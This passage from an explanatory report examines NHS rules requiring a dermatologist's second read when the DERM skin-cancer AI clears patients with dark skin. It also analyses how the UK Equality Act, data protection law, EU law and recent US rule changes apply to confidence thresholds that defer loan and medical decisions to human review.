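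The case against the rule is that it denies patients with black or brown skin the main benefit of DERM, a fast all-clear, and exposes them to more false alarms. In the evaluation, 147 of every 1,000 patients cleared by DERM had an extra review, and the hospital then discharged them too. The evaluators' economic analysis found that dropping the extra review for everyone gave slightly better costs and health at every site, although they considered the analysis broadly inconclusive.

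Skin Analytics raised another objection when NICE's draft guidance would have limited DERM to research. It argued that DERM was being held to a standard that human care has never had to meet, because nobody has good figures for how accurate doctors are on dark skin in the same setting. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it has less force against the final rule, which lets patients with black or brown skin use DERM and adds a review by a doctor. One clinician whose hospital used DERM told NICE that sending patients with darker skin for a dermatologist's review "does not negatively impact patient care or experience".

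Under the rule, patients with dark skin wait longer for the all-clear than patients with lighter skin, but they may be no worse off than they would be at a hospital without DERM. NHS England describes a "dual pathway" in which their images go both to DERM and to a dermatologist-led clinic that reviews images remotely. The clinic's review is much the same as the one they would have had before DERM.

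Patients whom DERM can't discharge could even wait less than before, because other people's automatic discharges shorten the queue. Suppose a clinic can review 105 cases a day and receives 100. In the simple queue described earlier, the average time to a decision is 0.2 days. If DERM removes 39 of the 100, the average for the remaining patients drops to about 0.02 days. But NICE isn't convinced that DERM frees dermatologists' time overall, because some patients with harmless but troublesome conditions may move to the non-urgent queue.

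Nobody appears to have published waiting times by skin type, which would resolve much of this uncertainty. Skin Analytics says that the average wait for a first appointment at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital fell from 14 days to 3 after it introduced the service. That average covers all patients, and the extra wait for a second read presumably comes after the first appointment, so the figure wouldn't include it. The evaluators couldn't tell whether DERM reduced waiting times at all, because the hospitals' data had gaps.

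NICE's equality assessment doesn't fill this gap either. It reports that the guidance creates "no barriers to initial access" for any group, but a patient can have full access to DERM and still wait weeks longer than others for the result to count.

### Whether the extra review will end

Second reads produce evidence that could justify ending them. A doctor who checks the lesions DERM has cleared will find some of the cancers it missed. Without that check, a missed cancer usually becomes known only when the patient comes back. Saketos and colleagues describe this feedback problem.

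NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) gives the company a strong reason to collect this evidence. It lists accuracy on skin types V and VI as essential, so NICE can't recommend DERM for routine use in any patient without it. But the plan sets no minimum number of cancers for this evidence. Skin Analytics had already complained that the draft guidance was unclear on this point.

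A reasonable standard might be to show that DERM catches at least 95% of cancers on dark skin. That would take 72 cancers in a row without a miss, or about 110 with one miss. At the rate seen so far, 72 cancers would require about 5,300 lesions, which is achievable.

Melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma matter most, but gathering enough evidence on these alone would take much longer. If 0.4% of patients with skin types V and VI have one of these cancers, finding 72 cases would require about 18,000 such patients. DERM's pathways handled about 75,000 patients a year in the two years to November 2025, and the company puts the share with these skin types at 6–8%. At that rate, reaching 18,000 would take three to four years, or longer if DERM missed one of the cancers. The expansion in the South East should speed this up.

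The company may already have enough data on skin cancers as a whole. Skin Analytics says on its website that DERM has caught every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed on skin types V and VI since 2020, and that more than 260,000 patients have now gone through its NHS pathways. If 6% of those patients had these skin types, and cancer was as common as in the first 1,981 lesions, there should have been well over 100 cancers among them. Catching every one would be strong evidence, but the company doesn't say how many there were, so the claim is hard to assess.

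The more formal results from 2026 don't show whether accuracy differs by skin colour. McLauchlan and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, cover 150,854 patients and report that DERM detected 96.9% of melanomas, 98.1% of squamous cell carcinomas and 97.9% of basal cell carcinomas, but they don't break these figures down by skin type. Walton and colleagues planned to compare skin colours but found no suitable data.

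The rule could also distort the comparison it is meant to enable. As hospitals stop second reads for patients with lighter skin, they will find fewer of DERM's misses on light skin, while doctors will keep checking every discharge on dark skin. DERM could then appear less accurate on dark skin only because doctors look harder for its mistakes there. McLauchlan and colleagues avoided this problem by including only lesions that had a second read. To keep the comparison fair, hospitals would have to continue checking at least a random sample of discharges on lighter skin.

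The extra review may well become permanent. NHS England told NICE that human review "may continue to be appropriate in a small subset of our population". The review costs the NHS little and delays few patients, so neither the cost nor the delay is likely to create much pressure to end it. Whoever ended it would also have to accept responsibility for any cancer that DERM then missed, whereas nobody reports the longer waits it causes.

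NICE could make an indefinite extension less likely by deciding in advance how many cancers, and how few misses, would be enough to end the rule. It could also relax the rule in stages. The first stage could allow automatic discharge when DERM's scores are far below every cancer threshold, while keeping second reads for less certain cases and a random sample of the rest. Patients with dark skin would then start getting quick answers while doctors kept checking for mistakes.

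## When unequal deferral is unlawful discrimination

The NHS rule explicitly mentions skin colour. Most deferral rules don't mention any group, and send one group to review more often only as a side effect. Under British law, an organisation can try to justify a side effect like this, but it can almost never justify treating people differently because of their race.

### A neutral threshold under the Equality Act

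The Equality Act 2010 covers anyone who provides a service to the public, such as a lender, or carries out a public function, such as the police. It protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability. Sargeant and colleagues believe they are the first to analyse how the Act applies to rules based on a model's uncertainty.

In their system, a person makes every decision, normally with the model's prediction on the screen. When the model is too uncertain, the system withholds the prediction and the person decides without it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

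H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when both answers are equally likely. With only two answers, a limit on entropy works exactly like a confidence threshold. A threshold of 90% confidence, for example, is an entropy limit of 0.47.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Sargeant and colleagues think a court is unlikely to find it in unequal deferral. A rule that names no group can still discriminate directly if it relies on something that corresponds exactly to a group, as pregnancy does to being female. Entropy does not correspond exactly to race or sex, because it also depends on the quality of the data, conflicting information about a person and how well the model fits. Sargeant and colleagues accept that the question is open, since some legal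 scholars take a broader view of when an algorithm discriminates directly.

The more likely claim is indirect discrimination, which has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone. The threshold qualifies.
2. The claimant shows that it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. The organisation then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

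If the organisation fails at the third step, the rule is unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate.

### Applicants with thin credit records

Sargeant and colleagues apply these steps to the hypothetical loan example from the start, in which two applicants would both repay a loan. One has a long credit history, and the model gives a 96% chance of repayment, an entropy of 0.24. The other has a thin record and gets 80%, an entropy of 0.72. The limit is 0.47, so the loan officer sees a "low risk" prediction for the first applicant and none for the second, who gets the slower and less consistent manual review.

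Sargeant and colleagues argue that if thin records are more common in one ethnic group, this inferior process is itself a particular disadvantage. A claimant would then not have to prove that the lender refused more people from the group. A court might be hard to persuade, because the law usually treats human judgment as a protection. The claim is stronger if the extra uncertainty arises because the model is poorly calibrated for the group, which the developer could have corrected.

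The lender would probably say that it aims to avoid wrong decisions, which is legitimate. But it also has to show that withholding predictions serves this aim and is reasonably necessary. Suppose the system withholds predictions for 300 applicants, and officers wrongly refuse 30 of them, compared with 36 if they had seen the predictions. Withholding the predictions then spares six people a wrong refusal and makes 300 wait. If officers instead wrongly refused 40 without the predictions, the lender's justification would fail because withholding them would have increased wrong refusals.

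Even a rule that helps can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same purpose. Sargeant and colleagues list three alternatives: recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and showing the prediction with a warning. The first two have drawbacks. Ordinary recalibration barely changes who has the lowest confidence. Recalibrating each group separately, like setting separate thresholds, requires the lender to treat people differently by group.

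Better data may be a more useful alternative. Fannie Mae, a government-backed American mortgage company, has since added rent payments to the information its automated underwriting software considers. That could help applicants who have always paid their rent but have borrowed little.

### What lenders' figures show

No lender appears to have published how often its model refers applicants from each group to manual review because it is uncertain. The closest figures come from *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), which analysed nearly nine million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Software that did not use race recommended whether to accept each application, and a human underwriter then made the decision.

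| Per 100 applicants | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleared by the software | 5 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Not cleared, but approved by the lender | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cleared, but refused by the lender | 5.5 | 9.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Refused by the lender in total | 8 | 18 | 11 | 10 |

(The two middle rows follow from the paper's rounded rates, so they could be off by up to 0.75.)

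The software failed to clear Black applicants nearly three times as often as white applicants. Underwriters then approved about 40% of the Black applicants it hadn't cleared. But in every group, more people lost a loan at the human stage than gained one. Some of those refusals were probably sound, because underwriters also check income and the value of the property.

These figures are only a rough guide to deferral, because the software withholds its recommendation when a loan looks risky or breaks a programme's rules, not when the model is uncertain. Most of the Black–white gap in clearance reflects measured differences in risk. It shrank from 8.5 percentage points to 1.5 when Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans. A British lender with similar figures would probably have to defend its rule at the third step, by showing that the risk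 factors predict default.

The study also has some evidence on waiting. In a survey of people who had recently taken out a mortgage, Black borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to say that their closing date had slipped, and far more likely to say that delays had forced them to redo paperwork. These gaps remained after the researchers allowed for differences in the loans and borrowers. Deferral alone can't explain them, and the survey leaves out everyone who gave up or was refused.

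### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues would rather show the officer every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones, which they call "selective friction". The applicant with an 80% chance of repayment would then go through the same process as everyone else, and the officer would still see a prediction that is right four times out of five. This makes the flag easier to defend as proportionate, though a court would still apply the same three steps to it.

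But people may ignore the flag. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS reoffending score at sentencing if it came with written warnings about its limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and tend to anchor on the score they have seen. Flags that appear too often will also lose their effect.

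A flag that people do notice could be worse. Suppose the model predicts that an applicant will repay but flags the prediction as uncertain, and the officer refuses the loan. The officer may know something that the model doesn't, but may also take the flag as a sign that the applicant is risky, or as an excuse to act on a prejudice. If one group gets more flags, it will also get more of these refusals. An officer could also approve a good applicant whom the model wrongly marked as high risk, but Sargeant and colleagues don't expect this to happen reliably. They say that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already ahead, citing a study by Angelova and colleagues. That study was about bail judges, so it's weaker support for a claim about lending than they suggest.

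They say they don't know whether flags improve decisions. They argue that flags are legally safer than withholding predictions, but that doesn't make flags better for applicants. They suggest recording the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the officer agreed or disagreed. A lender could use these records to check whether officers overturn flagged approvals more often for some groups than for others.

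The legal advantage also depends on a person deciding every case. If a bank automatically approves high-confidence cases and sends the rest to an officer, showing the officer a flagged prediction may improve the decision, but the applicant still goes through the slower process.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A lender could even out its deferral rates by setting a different confidence threshold for each group. Suppose a common threshold of 90% defers 10% of group A and 30% of group B, while thresholds of 94% for A and 84% for B would defer 20% of each. Under the separate thresholds, an applicant for whom the model is 88% confident goes to an officer if they are in A but gets an automatic decision if they are in B.

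If the model's answer is "approve", the applicant in A waits because of their group. If it is "refuse", the applicant in B is refused by a machine, whereas a person would have reviewed the case of someone in A. Either applicant could claim direct discrimination, and the lender couldn't defend itself by showing the rule was proportionate. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) quotes two Supreme Court judges on this point, from a case about admissions to a Jewish school. Lord Phillips said that a policy directly favouring one racial group discriminates against everyone outside it. Lady Hale said that "the law admits of no defence", however benign the motives.

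Using separate thresholds to reduce indirect discrimination can create direct discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues list separate thresholds as a less discriminatory alternative but don't discuss this problem.

The lender's best answer is probably section 158 of the Equality Act, which Parliament passed the year after the school case. That section allows proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, or to meet a group's different needs. The lender could argue that thin records are such a disadvantage. It would then need evidence that separate thresholds reduce the disadvantage, and that better data or a different model wouldn't do so just as well. No British court appears to have decided whether section 158 covers a confidence threshold.

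Methods that use group labels only in training are easier to defend, because every applicant faces the same rule. They may still leave a gap in deferral rates, which the lender would have to justify in the usual way.

### A rule that names skin colour

The Equality Act's definition of race includes colour, so nobody in a case about the NHS rule would need to argue over whether colour is a proxy for race. The dispute would be about whether a second read is less favourable treatment.

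A patient with dark skin could cite the longer wait as a disadvantage, and the NHS's good intentions would be no defence. The NHS could reply that a doctor's check is ordinary care and therefore no disadvantage. It could also argue that the Act only allows comparisons between people in materially similar circumstances, and that a patient for whom DERM's accuracy is unproven isn't in the same position as one for whom it is well established. But skin colour is the only reason DERM's accuracy is unproven for the patient, which weakens the second argument.

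A patient with light skin could bring the opposite claim. If DERM sent them home with a melanoma that a dermatologist would have caught, they could say that the NHS had denied them a benefit because of their colour. The NHS could rely on positive action, since patients with dark skin arguably have a different need until someone has tested DERM properly on them. But the more the NHS stresses the value of the second read in its defence, the harder it becomes to explain why patients with light skin don't get one.

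No court appears to have decided whether a deferral rule like this is lawful. Most patients are unlikely to sue over a short wait for a doctor's opinion. A patient whose cancer was missed has a much stronger reason to sue, although an ordinary negligence claim might be simpler than a discrimination claim.

Rewriting the rule in neutral terms may not help. The NHS could require a second read for any skin type on which DERM had assessed fewer than, say, 100 confirmed cancers. If only the darkest skin types fell below that number, a court might well decide that the rule corresponded exactly to colour.

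Section 149 of the Act also requires public bodies, before they act, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equal opportunities (*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, 2021). In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body that buys a model without asking about calibration within groups probably fails the duty too. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that never measures how long patients of different skin colours wait. Private lenders have no such duty, so an unequal threshold may go unnoticed until an applicant complains.

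### Rights to a human decision in the UK and the EU

Data protection law gives people a separate route to human review. The EU's rules largely prohibit decisions made without a person if they have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the UK's rules used to be very similar. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's rules with new ones, fully in force since 5 February 2026. UK organisations can now make most such decisions automatically, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

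These rights apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. They therefore help people who got a confident automatic refusal. People whose cases went to a reviewer have, in theory, already had what the law offers. The rights do little for a patient whom the machine wrongly clears, because that patient won't know to ask for a review.

An organisation can avoid these obligations by involving a person. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), treats this as a legitimate choice for employers. Sargeant and colleagues worry that it rewards token review. An applicant whose file an officer looks at for ten seconds could lose the right to contest the decision and gain almost nothing in return.

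The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, although ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO published draft guidance in March 2026 that, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, requires involvement to be active and not tokenistic. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November.

It's also unclear whether sending someone to a queue is itself an automated decision. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* describes a significant effect as one with an equivalent impact on a person's "circumstances, behaviour, opportunities, or choices". A month's delay to a benefit payment could meet that description, and no person is involved when a threshold triggers the deferral. If a court held that the deferral was an automated decision, people could contest it as well as the final decision.

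The UK kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or racial origin. An organisation can make these decisions automatically only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If DERM's automatic discharge counts as a significant decision, which seems likely, it has to meet one of these conditions. A second read by a doctor doesn't have to, if the doctor really makes the decision. This somewhat supports the view that the second read is normal treatment and the automatic discharge is the exception.

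In the EU, the general prohibition remains, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A lender that uses the contract or consent exception must still offer human intervention. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, which makes it harder to escape the rules by adding a token reviewer. In a later case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, the court clarified that people must get enough information to check whether a decision was accurate.

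EU law on indirect discrimination resembles the Equality Act. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services such as loans, prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A separate directive covers sex discrimination. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, EU equality directives mainly cover employment, so a loan applicant has to rely on national law.

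### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

Americans call indirect discrimination "disparate impact". For decades, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed claims against a lender whose neutral practice had a discriminatory effect and no adequate justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule stating that the Act doesn't impose this liability, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as fulfilling the president's mandate.

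The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and two companies sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the plaintiffs' side, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October.

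For now, a lender whose neutral threshold sends far more Black applicants to manual review faces little legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unless someone can show intent to discriminate. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule doesn't change that act. Some states also have their own laws.

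A lender that used separate thresholds by race to correct the imbalance would take a greater legal risk, because the credit act still prohibits intentional discrimination. Special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups were one lawful way to take race into account, but the new rule severely limits them at for-profit lenders. Federal credit policy therefore now favours keeping a single threshold, however unequal its effects.

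Federal law gives loan applicants no general right to a human decision, but it normally requires a lender to notify them of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The 30 days start only when the lender has all the information it needs, so applicants can wait much longer if the lender keeps asking for more documents.
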